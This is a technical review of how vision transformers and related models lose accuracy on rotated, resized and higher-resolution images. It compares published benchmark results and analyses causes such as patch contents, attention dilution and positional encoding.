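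The team's results at 45°, a loss of 13.3 points for ViT-L/16 and 13.1 for a ViT-H, make this reading more likely. If the quarter-turn set contained no upright images, the team's models would lose about as much accuracy from a quarter turn as from a 45° tilt, whereas all four of Maheshwari's models lost far more from the quarter turn. If the set did include upright images, the quarter-turn loss would be about 1.3 times the 45° loss, which is still a lower ratio than Maheshwari's but is also above 1. This comparison is uncertain because the ViT-H in the 45° test has patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The models the team trained with a different, label-free recipe have that patch size, so the 45° figures may not belong to the DeiT III models at all.

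Under either reading, the newer ViT-L/16 loses less accuracy on quarter turns than the older one. Maheshwari's ViT-L/16 lost an average of 26.8 points over the two quarter turns and the upside-down flip. The DeiT III model lost 17.9 points, a third less, or only 13.4 if every image was turned. It keeps roughly 79% of its accuracy on turned images, compared with 66% for the older model. DeiT III's training doesn't include rotated images, so something else in the training must be responsible, such as the longer schedule or the other augmentations, but no experiment here isolates the cause.

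An ordinary ViT can also be almost unaffected by rotation if the objects in its images have no usual orientation. Nordström and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-L/16 on about 354,000 images of blood and bone marrow cells and tested it on 21 classes of white blood cell. Rotating the test images made a negligible difference, although nothing in the architecture handles rotation. The cells in the training images presumably lay at all angles already. The ImageNet losses of 13 and 30 points came from ViTs trained on upright photographs, so the same loss should not be expected on microscope slides.

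### Random tilts

Rahman and colleagues rotated each image by a random angle instead of a fixed one. They tested the ViT-B/16 from the previous section, a ResNet-50 and DINOv2-Base. DINOv2 is a family of ViTs trained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs; a classifier added afterwards assigns the ImageNet classes.

| Range of random angles | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-Base | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
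| Upright accuracy | 81.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% |
| Drop within ±15° (points) | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Drop within ±30° | 4.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Drop within ±45° | 6.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Drop within ±60° | 9.0 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Retained accuracy within ±60° | 89.0% | 95.4% | 90.7% |

The drops look mild because each range includes many small tilts. Subtracting the smaller range from the larger one, as in the previous section, gives the accuracy for the larger tilts alone. For ViT-B/16, the mean accuracy for tilts between 45° and 60° is 4 × 72.66 − 3 × 74.83, or about 66%, a loss of 15.5 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 15.4 points for ResNet-50 and 8.1 for DINOv2. The subtraction magnifies random errors, so these estimates could easily be off by half a point or more.

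It is unclear whether these three baselines are untreated. According to the main text, the team fine-tuned the released models on ImageNet. According to the appendix, they evaluated the public weights directly, but the same passage also describes 15 epochs of fine-tuning with RandAugment, which includes moderate rotations. If the baselines were fine-tuned this way, they were probably trained on some rotated images, and a model without that training would probably lose more accuracy. The paper also reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, but those models were trained with random rotations and so can't serve as untreated baselines.

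For ViT-B/16, the two sets of measurements agree well. Interpolating linearly between Maheshwari's measurements and averaging over all angles up to 30° gives a loss of 4.1 points, while Rahman and colleagues measured 4.4. For ±45°, Maheshwari's average is 7.2 points and Rahman's is 6.8. The newer ViT-B/16 is 5 points more accurate on upright images but loses practically the same number of points when images are rotated.

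The results for ResNet-50 agree much less. Over ±30°, Maheshwari's curve implies an average loss of 3.6 points, Rahman and colleagues measured 2.8, and Engstrom and colleagues, in the experiment described in the previous section, measured 8.1. Different training could explain the lowest figure, since that network is also more accurate on upright images. But the other two networks have almost the same accuracy on upright images, 76.1% and 76.0%, and one loses more than twice as much as the other. The teams probably rotated the images differently, for example by using a different fill colour or interpolation, or by cropping before rather than after the rotation. A gap of 4 or 5 points between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with the models, so comparisons within a single paper are much more reliable.

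### Model size and pretraining

Larger models lose less accuracy. In Maheshwari's test, ViT-L/16 lost 3.5 points less than ViT-B/16 at both 45° and 90°, and ResNet-152 lost 2.9 points less than ResNet-50 at 45° and 1.5 points less at 90°. The advantage shrinks as models get larger. ViT-H/14 has twice as many parameters as ViT-L/16, but in the quarter-turn test of Nordström and colleagues it lost only 0.8 points less, or 1.1 if the set includes upright images. Increasing model size alone is unlikely to eliminate the loss, at least with this kind of training.

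Pretraining appears to matter more. DINOv2-Base is about the same size as ViT-B/16, but its accuracy dropped by 1.5 points instead of 4.4 for rotations within ±30°, and by 3.9 instead of 9.0 within ±60°. At exactly 45°, where two of the bands meet, its loss should be around 6 points, less than half the 13.3 points that Nordström and colleagues found for a supervised ViT-L/16. The most obvious explanation is the training data, 142 million images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million, which must include more objects at unusual angles. But DINOv2 was also trained without labels and with a different objective, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

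This robustness may not extend to larger rotations or other tasks. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that when DINOv2 outlines objects instead of naming them, a 90° rotation lowers the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.762 to 0.456, where 1 is the maximum. Rahman and colleagues did not test classification beyond 60°, so it is unclear whether DINOv2 names objects as reliably in sideways photographs as in tilted ones.

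Results for CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions, also hint that pretraining matters. Yung and colleagues tested two CLIP models on SI-Score's rotated objects. Relative to accuracy at each model's best angle, both lost less at other angles than a standard ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points higher. This doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP classified more of the rotated objects correctly.

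### Do ViTs lose more than convolutional networks?

In Maheshwari's test, rotation reduced the accuracy of ViTs modestly more than that of ResNets. At 45°, ViT-B/16 lost 1.4 points more than ResNet-50, and ViT-L/16 lost 0.8 more than ResNet-152. At 90°, the differences grew to 3.6 and 1.6 points. As a result, ViT-B/16 trails ResNet-50 by 3.2 points on images rotated 90°, despite leading by 0.4 on upright ones. Missing corners can't explain the ViTs' larger losses, because the difference is greatest at 90°, where the corners are intact.

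Rahman and colleagues also found that the supervised ViT-B/16 lost more accuracy than the supervised ResNet-50, dropping 4.4 points against 2.8 for rotations within ±30°. But the ViT started from a higher accuracy and stayed ahead in every range, with 72.7% against 70.7% within ±60°, so it is still the better choice of the two for tilted photographs. DINOv2, also a ViT, had the highest accuracy and the smallest drop.

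In SI-Score, Yung and colleagues matched models more carefully by pairing ViTs with ResNets from the BiT family that had the same pretraining data and similar ImageNet accuracy. When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 and its paired ResNet were about equally robust to object rotation, with the ResNet perhaps slightly ahead. When pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the ViT was slightly ahead. Yung and colleagues describe both differences as quite small. They also found a slight difference between two ResNet-50s with different normalisation layers, so a detail inside a convolutional network can matter too.

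The CLIP model built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, was more robust to rotation than the one built on ViT-B/32, a ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Patches that large give the ViT only 49 tokens for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the result may not hold for ViTs with the more common patch size of 16.

These tests suggest that supervised ViTs are a little more sensitive to rotation than convolutional networks with the same accuracy on upright images, especially at 90°. The difference is at most 4 points in the matched comparisons. Both kinds of model lose 25 to 30 points at 90°, so most of the loss is not specific to ViTs.

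### Vision-language models

Many ViTs now serve as the "eyes" of a chatbot: the ViT turns the picture into vectors, and a language model reads them and answers questions. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, tested whether such systems can tell how a picture has been turned. They chose photographs with a clear upright orientation, turned each by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counter-clockwise, and asked for the angle as a multiple-choice question. Guessing would score 25%. On the smaller of their two sets, with 50 photographs, the shares of correct answers were:

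| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every upright picture as upright and most upside-down pictures as upside down, but they were right about sideways pictures only about half the time. This is the pattern we would expect if the models detected that a picture was on its side and then guessed which side. GPT-5's scores for the two sideways orientations add up to exactly 100%. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

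A separate test supports this explanation for an older model, GPT-4o. Niu and colleagues showed it only sideways pictures and asked which way they had been rotated. It answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80% of the time, whichever way was correct. Fine-tuning a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs helped only partly. The fine-tuned model identified around 80% of the upside-down pictures, but its scores on the two sideways orientations kept fluctuating, one rising as the other fell.

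RotBench tests whether a model can identify an image's angle, not how much accuracy it loses when recognising rotated objects. A perfectly rotation-invariant ViT would produce the same vectors for all four orientations, so a chatbot that relied on it could recognise every object but have no way to tell the angle. Neither a high nor a low RotBench score therefore shows how robust a model's object recognition is to rotation.

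The features produced by current image encoders carry information about the angle of rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests this on handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets. A linear classifier received the features of an upright character and of its rotated copy, and had to choose among nine angles from 10° to 90°. It was right 93.3% of the time with features from DINOv2, 83.1% with CLIP and 83.3% with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where guessing would give 11.1%. Yet the complete Qwen model scored only 50.7% on a rotation task with Omniglot characters. The encoder's features contained the angle information, but the language model failed to use it. This sensitivity to angle could hurt a classifier built on the same features, since the features of a rotated object may no longer match those it learned from upright ones.

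## How much accuracy is lost when images or objects change size?

ViTs lose much less accuracy when objects look larger than usual than when they look smaller. In Maheshwari's 2022 tests, a ViT-B/16 lost about 5 points of top-1 accuracy when the picture was enlarged to 1.75 times its usual size, and 18 points when it was shrunk to half its width. Accuracy can fall even further when the same picture is supplied with many more pixels. Eleven public ViTs lost between 14 and 57 points at four times the training width, although several newer encoders lose almost no accuracy as the resolution rises.

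### Zooming the whole picture

Maheshwari also tested the two ViTs and two ResNets from the rotation tests on ImageNet validation images rescaled to between 0.2 and 1.75 times their original width and height. The second column of the table is based on a 224 by 224 pixel canvas with 196 patches, and the other columns give the accuracy drop in points.

| Scale | What the model receives | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | ResNet-152 |
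|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | whole picture on 8 patches | 69.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| 0.3 | whole picture on 18 patches | 49.3 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| 0.4 | whole picture on 31 patches | 29.7 | 30.5 | 28.2 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | whole picture on 49 patches | 17.7 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | whole picture on 96 patches | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | whole picture on 125 patches | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
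| 1.2 | 69% of the picture | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 44% of the picture | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 1.75 | 33% of the picture | 5.3 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

For ViT-B/16, shrinking an image to half its original width lowers accuracy about as much as rotating it by 45°, and shrinking it to 0.4 times its width lowers accuracy about as much as rotating it by 90°. Enlarging or shrinking the image by 10% lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 0.2 times the original width, the model still classifies 7% of images correctly, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

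A fair comparison of shrinking and enlarging uses equal ratios, so shrinking to 0.8 times the original size should be compared with enlarging to 1.25 times. ViT-B/16 loses 2.8 points from that shrinking and about 1.1 from that enlargement, a figure interpolated from the measurements at 1.2 and 1.3. At a ratio of 1.75, it loses roughly 12 points from shrinking and 5.3 from enlarging. ResNet-50 shows no such asymmetry for small changes (1.9 points for shrinking and 2.0 for enlarging), but at a ratio of 1.75 it loses about 11 points from shrinking and 8 from enlarging.

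The ViTs handle zooming in better than the ResNets of matching accuracy, by 2.7 and 2.5 points at 1.75 times, but do slightly worse when the image shrinks to half its width. Both differences are small compared with the accuracy that all four models lose at 0.4 times and below.

A model's accuracy can drop by only 5 points when two thirds of the picture is cut off, partly because most objects are near the centre and much of the part cut off is background. Training on random resized crops, which often enlarge the object, probably helps as well.

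### Lost detail or small size?

Zooming out leaves the picture with fewer pixels, makes the object cover fewer patches, and fills the rest of the canvas with an empty border. At a scale of 0.3, the picture is about 67 pixels wide and the border fills 91% of the input.

In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of ten vision-language models, most of them ViTs, on 15 datasets. To isolate the effect of losing pixels, they shrank each image to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels a side and then enlarged it to the model's usual input size, so the object lost fine detail but kept its apparent size and number of patches. They report that performance starts to degrade only below 64 by 64 pixels.

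A 64-pixel image has about as much detail as Maheshwari's pictures shrunk to 0.3 times their original size, where the two ViTs lost 48 and 49 points. Most of that loss therefore probably comes from the small apparent size and the border rather than the missing pixels. The comparison is rough because Pathak and colleagues' models were trained on captioned images and classify by matching a picture to a text such as "a photo of a dog". If the comparison holds, cropping away the border and enlarging a tiny picture should restore much of the lost accuracy without adding any information.

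The border itself may also lower accuracy. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) cites a benchmark in which padding images changed the accuracy of vision-language models, even though the padding added no image content.

Below 64 pixels, lost detail also reduces accuracy, and it must account for part of the 69-point loss at 0.2 times scale, where the picture is only 45 pixels wide. In Pathak and colleagues' tests at 16 by 16 pixels, larger models were more robust, and CLIP's convolutional versions were the least robust. Models built for larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, generally did worse than their 224-pixel counterparts, which the team suspects is because enlarging the tiny image to that size takes heavier interpolation. Many of the errors confused similar classes, such as a vulture and a bald eagle.

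### Changing only the object's size

In 2021, Yung and colleagues tested matched ViTs and ResNets on SI-Score's size set, whose images have no empty border. The two models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were about equally robust to changes in object size. When trained on ImageNet alone, the ResNet seemed slightly better than the ViT at classifying small objects. The team calls these differences quite small.

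A ResNet-50 with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects than one with batch normalisation, but less accurate on objects covering at least 40% of the image. (The two methods differ in which values they average when they rescale the network's features.) Djolonga and colleagues also found that ResNets' accuracy became more uniform across object sizes as the pretraining set grew. CLIP may have a slight advantage on small objects, relative to its own best accuracy, but a standard ResNet-50 may be more robust on medium-sized ones.

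*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) gives average accuracies for seven ViTs on SI-Score before its proposed fine-tuning. AugReg, like DeiT, is a training recipe for the same basic architecture.

| Model | Resized objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.6% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L | 54.8% | 40.7% |
| AugReg ViT-S | 55.4% | 40.6% |
| AugReg ViT-B | 60.6% | 48.1% |
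| AugReg ViT-L | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S | 51.6% | 36.7% |
| DeiT-B | 54.6% | 39.3% |

All seven models score between about 78% and 86% on ImageNet, but the gap between those scores and their SI-Score results does not measure the loss due to size, because objects pasted on unrelated backgrounds are harder to recognise at any size. A model could also fail on nearly all very small objects and still have a respectable SI-Score average, because sizes from 1% to 10% of the image account for at most 12,280 of the 92,884 pictures, or about 13%.

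Every model is 10 to 17 points less accurate on the rotated objects than on the resized ones, even though the rotation set contains no object smaller than 20% of the image. Upright objects of varying size are apparently easier for these models than medium and large objects at all angles, although the two sets do not contain exactly the same mix of objects.

*Tilt your Head* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Its method for making trained classifiers more robust to changes in rotation and size significantly improved a ViT-B/16's accuracy on SI-Score's rotated objects but did not change its accuracy on resized ones. The paper hypothesizes that there was less to gain on resized objects because ordinary ImageNet photographs already vary a lot in object size.

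### Raising the resolution

A higher resolution gives the model more patches without cropping the picture or adding a border. *Spread Too Thin* (Bruce, 2026) tested eleven public ImageNet classifiers at about 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the number of tokens they had in training. At the largest size, images were 896 pixels a side instead of 224 for nine of the classifiers, and 1,024 instead of 256 for the other two.

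The table shows how much accuracy the six models with ordinary positional encodings lose when the original photographs are resized to the larger input. The last column uses Bruce's correction to the attention scores.

| Model | Accuracy at 224 | Drop at 320 (points) | Drop at 448 | Drop at 640 | Drop at 896 | Drop at 896, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 15.9 | 38.7 | 19.9 |
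| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 0.0 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8% | 0.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4% | −0.3 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1% | −0.1 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8% | −0.2 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 10.6 |

Doubling the number of patches does not reduce accuracy, and three of the six models gain a little. Beyond that, the loss grows quickly. Larger models lose less when the training recipe is the same, with DeiT-B losing half as much as DeiT-S at 896 pixels. The recipe also matters, since AugReg2 ViT-B loses far more than DeiT III-B, which is the same size.

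Bruce also enlarged the 224-pixel crop instead of the original photograph, which adds patches but no detail. This lowered accuracy at 896 pixels by another 2 to 10 points for these six models. Across all eleven models, the total loss ranged from 13.8 points for AugReg ViT-L to 56.9 for a small ViT with rotary positions. Rotary encodings mark a patch's position by rotating its query and key vectors, so they have no learned grid of 196 positions to stretch. The three models that use them still lost accuracy, so interpolating learned encodings cannot fully explain the losses.

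### Attention dilution

Bruce's explanation starts from the way attention assigns its weights. If patch j has score sⱼ, its weight is

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_N)),

where N is the number of tokens. Suppose one patch matters and its score exceeds that of n equally unimportant patches by g. The odds in its favour are then

e^g / n.

With n = 196 and g = 5.28, the important patch gets half of all the attention. At 896 pixels there are 16 times as many patches. If the scores stay the same, the odds fall to 1 in 16 and the patch's share drops from 50% to about 6%. The correction multiplies every score by

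λ = ln N / ln N_train,

where N_train is the number of tokens at the training resolution. Going from 197 tokens to 3,137 gives λ = 1.52, which raises the lead g to 8.04 and the share back to almost exactly half. The correction requires no training and changes nothing at the original resolution.

Attention in the six models in the table spreads out much as this account predicts. The entropy of the class token's attention, which measures how evenly the weights are distributed, grew by 0.98 to 1.00 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the patch count, close to the predicted 1. The highest score barely changed.

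The correction raised accuracy at the highest resolution for all eleven models on the resized photographs, by 0.6 to 18.8 points, and for ten of them on the enlarged crops. But it closed a median of only 33% of the gap on the photographs and 23% on the crops, and no model returned to its original accuracy. Only 448 of the 50,000 photographs are large enough to have real detail at 896 pixels. On those 448, the correction added an average of 5.7 points for the six models in the table, with a wide 95% interval of 0.4 to 12.0.

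One multiplier does not suit every model. At 16 times the patches, the multiplier that keeps the odds on an attention head's top patch unchanged is 1 + ln(16)/g, where g is that patch's lead over the others. A head with a large lead therefore needs less correction than λ provides. AugReg2 ViT-B had the largest typical lead of the six models. On 10,000 held-out enlarged crops, its accuracy was 46.6% both without the correction and with λ = 1.52, but 52.8% with a multiplier of 1.2.

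However, spreading attention over more patch tokens accounts for only a small part of the loss by itself. Bruce copied each patch token 16 times inside the model at the training resolution, so attention spread over 16 times as many tokens but each region of the picture kept the same relative weight. Seven public models lost only 0.8 to 6.1 points of accuracy this way, but they lost 19 to 48 points when the crop was actually enlarged. The rest of the loss presumably comes from what the new patches contain and how the model represents their positions, since an enlarged crop changes both.

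Copying dilutes the attention on the class token and on registers (extra tokens that some ViTs use as scratch space), because these are not copied. A second correction raises only their attention scores, by ln 16. On enlarged crops, it raised accuracy by 19.6 points for AugReg2 ViT-B and by 3.2 to 16.4 points for three other models, but lowered it by about 2 points for each of the remaining three. The share of the loss that dilution explains therefore varies between models, and Bruce does not settle why multiplying the scores helps as much as it does.

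### Encoders that handle many resolutions

Many current vision-language models handle images ranging from thumbnails to scanned pages, so their developers often train the image encoder at varying resolutions. *Mage-VL* (2026) compares these encoders with fixed-resolution ones by training a linear classifier on each encoder's frozen features. SigLIP2, a ViT trained at a fixed resolution, fell from about 85.9% accuracy on ImageNet with 256 tokens to about 84.7% with 676. Mage-ViT, trained at varying resolutions, kept improving and exceeded 86.3% at 676 tokens. The accuracy of MoonViT, another variable-resolution encoder, did not drop sharply either, but it was much lower throughout (77.2% at 256 tokens). The encoders also differ in their training data and objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varying the resolution.

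The DINO encoders' accuracy is similarly steady across input sizes. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these accuracies on ImageNet. DINOv2's input sizes differ from those shown by up to 8 pixels.

| Model | 256 pixels | 384 | 512 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 83.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% |
| DINOv3-L | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
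| DINOv2-B | 82.5% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 84.6% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% |

Going from 256 to 768 pixels multiplies the number of patches by nine, yet none of these four models lost more than 0.2 points. Bruce's six models lost 5 to 16 points at eight times the patches. But Song and colleagues trained a new linear classifier for each resolution, which could adapt to any shift in the features, while Bruce kept the classifiers unchanged. The DINO figures therefore show that the features remain useful at high resolution, but not that an existing classifier would keep working. DINOv2-B's accuracy peaks at 518 pixels, the largest size used in its training, and falls by half a point beyond it.

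*Clipstral* (2026), which introduces an encoder for images, video and text, reports stable performance from 224 to 1,036 pixels. An encoder with this kind of stability can still miss small things in a large picture. The same paper tests several encoders on images where the answer depends on a small detail that people can make out. On the full images, every model scored within 10 points of the 36% expected by chance. Part of the failure comes from the text input, because the captions are long and some models cut them off before the relevant words.

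In vision-language models that adapt to the input's resolution, the number of patches or tiles can only change in whole steps. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* points out that enlarging a picture by a few pixels may therefore rearrange the whole grid. Two nearly identical sizes can then give the model quite different inputs.

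## Why do vision transformers lose accuracy under these changes?

The architecture of a standard ViT doesn't guarantee the same output when an image is rotated or resized, and training on mostly upright photographs does little to teach the model that consistency. A 90° rotation moves every patch to a new position and also rotates the pixels inside it. The rotated pixels and the way later layers have learned to process them matter more than the positional encoding, which ties each token to a position. Researchers often blame the positional encoding, but removing it from one ViT did not reduce the accuracy loss.

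### A quarter turn, patch by patch

A quarter turn moves the pixel at (x, y) to (y, n − 1 − x). In a 224 by 224 image with patches of 16 by 16, write x = 16a + u and y = 16b + v, so that (a, b) is the patch's place in the grid and (u, v) is the pixel's place in the patch. The turn then splits into two moves:

patch (a, b) → (b, 13 − a), and pixel (u, v) inside it → (v, 15 − u).

Rotating an image 90 degrees anti-clockwise turns both the patch grid and the contents of every patch. The top left patch moves to the bottom left corner, and a horizontal line inside it becomes vertical.

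Attention without positional encoding does not depend on the order of the patches, so if the patches only changed places, the class token and the prediction would stay the same.

The patch embedding does not correct for rotation of the pixels within a patch. Each column of its matrix E is a filter with a fixed weight for each pixel position. Suppose one filter adds up the top half of a 16 × 16 greyscale patch and subtracts the bottom half. If the top half is white (1) and the bottom half is black (0), the result is 128. After a quarter turn the white half is on the left, and the result is 64 − 64 = 0. After a half turn it is −128.

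Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eq.Bot*, a paper on robot control, work out what an equivariant ViT would need. Let R be the reordering of the 768 numbers in a patch, and let j be the place to which patch i moves. The token before the turn and the matching token after it are

tᵢ = xᵢE + pᵢ, and t′ⱼ = xᵢRE + pⱼ.

For equivariance, one fixed matrix Q has to convert every old token into its new version, t′ⱼ = tᵢQ. This works for all possible patches only if

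RE = EQ, and pⱼ = pᵢQ.

Standard training enforces neither condition. In ViT-Base, E is a square matrix, so if E has an inverse, Q = E⁻¹RE always satisfies the first condition. But the positional encodings then have to fit the same Q. Quarter turns move each place in the 14 by 14 grid through a cycle of four places, so the encodings of 49 places, one from each cycle, would determine the other 147. Every later layer's output would also have to change in a matching way when its input tokens are multiplied by Q, and ordinary attention and MLP layers are not constrained to do this.

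### Small turns and changes of size

A 10° rotation doesn't map any patch exactly onto another, so reordering the old tokens cannot reproduce the new ones. A tilted patch 16 pixels wide measures 18.5 pixels from its leftmost corner to its rightmost, so its contents spill into neighbouring grid cells. Near the centre of the image the contents move by only about 2 pixels, but in the middle of an edge they move by 18, more than the width of a patch.

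In Maheshwari's tests, ViT-B/16 lost 2 points of accuracy at 10° and 30 at 90°, even though a quarter turn keeps every patch whole and a 10° turn does not. The filter example suggests why. If the half-white patch tilts by 10° about its own centre, the filter's output drops only from 128 to 117. The contents of the patches have moved a little, but they still look much like what the network saw in training.

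Moving the patch grid without rotating the image also has a fairly small effect. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) tests this with frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models. Ercan ran each model four times on each picture, with the grid shifted by half a patch across, down, both or neither, then aligned the four outputs and averaged them. Averaging should help a lot if the outputs depend heavily on where the grid falls. On one set of street scenes, it raised the overlap between predicted and true regions only from 52.9% to 53.5%. The gain was larger for matching points between two views of the same scene, where DINOv2's score rose from 24.4% to 28.2%. Ercan did not test classification.

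Resizing changes how much of the picture each patch covers, so unlike a quarter turn, it can't simply reorder the patches. Doubling a picture's width and height spreads the contents of one patch over four, and halving them merges four patches into one. Stripes 4 pixels wide become 8 or 2 pixels wide, and a filter tuned to the original stripes responds differently. Raising the resolution enlarges the contents of the patches in the same way and also spreads attention over more patches.

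*What DINO saw* gives some evidence that the contents of the patches matter here too. It tests a DINOv2 model with no positional encoding. Briefly training this model on 518-pixel images improved its features on large images, even though it had no encodings to stretch to the larger grid. The paper concludes that such training mostly adapts the model to the size of things relative to a patch. Adapting to more tokens could also have helped, and the evidence is a visual comparison of features, with no accuracy figures. At 1,246 pixels, the same model's features depended more on local colour and texture, while those of the original DINOv2 still grouped the parts of each object together. Positional encoding may therefore help with very large objects.

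### Is the positional encoding to blame?

*REViT* (2026) calls positional encoding the "biggest hurdle" to building a simple ViT that is equivariant to rotations and reflections. This may well be true for exact equivariance, since a single encoding that violates pⱼ = pᵢQ is enough to break it. But that doesn't establish how much accuracy a ViT loses because of its positional encoding.

*What DINO saw* lets us check this for DINOv2. Its main aim was to remove traces of position from the features, because those traces cause problems on microscope images. The team switched off the learned positional encoding in the small version of DINOv2, then fine-tuned one copy with no encoding and another with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two patches in proportion to the distance between them. A quarter turn of a square grid changes none of these distances, so neither copy has a positional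 signal that the turn could disrupt.

The team then trained a linear classifier on each model's features to outline objects. To test it, they transformed the picture, computed the features, moved them back to their original places and applied the classifier. The scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Positional encoding | Unchanged | Rolled | Flipped upside down | Turned 90° | Loss at 90° |
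|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (original DINOv2) | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 | 0.306 |
| None | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 | 0.321 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 | 0.324 |

Rolling shifts the image sideways or vertically, and whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. This moves the patches but keeps their contents upright, and the scores barely change. The flip and the quarter turn also change the patches' contents, and the scores of all three models fall by between 0.27 and 0.33.

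The model without a positional encoding has no information about where a patch lies, so its entire loss of 0.321 must come from the turned pixels inside the patches. The original DINOv2, which has one, loses slightly less than this at 90° and slightly more under the flip. Positional encoding therefore explains little or none of the loss in this test.

This test supports only limited conclusions. The team fine-tuned both copies without augmentation to reproduce the original DINOv2's features, so the copies may have inherited its dependence on upright contents. A ViT trained from scratch without positional encoding might behave differently. The test also covers only one small model, and the task is outlining objects, not classifying whole images.

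A comparison between models provides further, though weaker, evidence that leftover positional information does not cause the loss under rotation. The same team measured how well a linear model could recover a patch's coordinates from its features. On microscope images, the linear model explained 76% of the variation in coordinates (R² = 0.76) for DINOv2-Base, but only 7% (R² = 0.07) for a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels. If positional information caused the loss, DINOv2 should be more sensitive to rotation. But in tests by Rahman and colleagues, DINOv2-Base lost less than half as much accuracy on tilted photographs as a supervised ViT-B/16. The two models also differ in their training data and objective, so this comparison is only suggestive.

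Santomauro, Portinale and Leonardi (2026) found in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* that the choice of positional encoding can affect accuracy on rotated images. They trained models on upright images and tested them on rotated ones, using four simple datasets: arrows, geometric shapes, printed digits and small pictures of clothes. An encoding called simPE, computed from the similarity between tokens, consistently beat a learned encoding, particularly at small and moderate angles.

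The paper's explanation for this is less convincing than the result. The paper proves that simPE changes by at most a constant times the change in the tokens, and so is stable under small rotations. But a learned encoding doesn't change at all, because it is the same for every picture, so stability can't explain simPE's advantage. The proof for small angles also rotates the token vectors themselves, but rotating the picture changes the tokens differently, because it alters the contents of the patches. A better encoding may still help with small tilts, as the experiments suggest, and the DINOv2 test did not cover those.

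### Local equivariance error

To find out which layers are responsible, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how a network responds to extremely small transformations. Write gₜ for a rotation by a small angle t. Rotate the picture by t, run the model, rotate the output back, and compare it with the output for the original picture. The Lie derivative is the difference per unit of angle as the angle shrinks to zero:

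Lf(x) = limit of [g₋ₜ f(gₜx) − f(x)] / t as t → 0.

A classifier's output is a list of class probabilities, which has no orientation to rotate back. For a classifier, the Lie derivative is therefore just the rate at which the probabilities change with the angle. If the probability of "dog" drops from 90% to 89.8% after a turn of 0.1°, that entry is −2 percentage points per degree. The local equivariance error (LEE) combines all the entries into one number:

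LEE = average over images of ‖Lf(x)‖² / (number of outputs).

The same definition works for shifts, changes of size and other continuous transformations.

One advantage of the Lie derivative is that it splits into contributions from individual layers. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f after h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of f's derivatives at h(x). The first term is the error that f introduces itself. The second is the error from h after f has amplified or damped it. Repeating this step through the network gives one term per layer. The terms can partly cancel, so their sizes add up to at least the total error and often to more.

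In the ViTs that Gruver and colleagues examined, the patch embedding contributed more error than any other single layer. The rest was spread about evenly over layer normalisation, the MLPs and attention. These figures are averages over only 20 images, and they measure error under shifts, not rotation or scaling. The researchers repeated the analysis for rotation and scaling on a ResNet-50, where each layer's share of the error was almost the same for all the transformations. The same probably holds for ViTs, but the published results do not confirm it.

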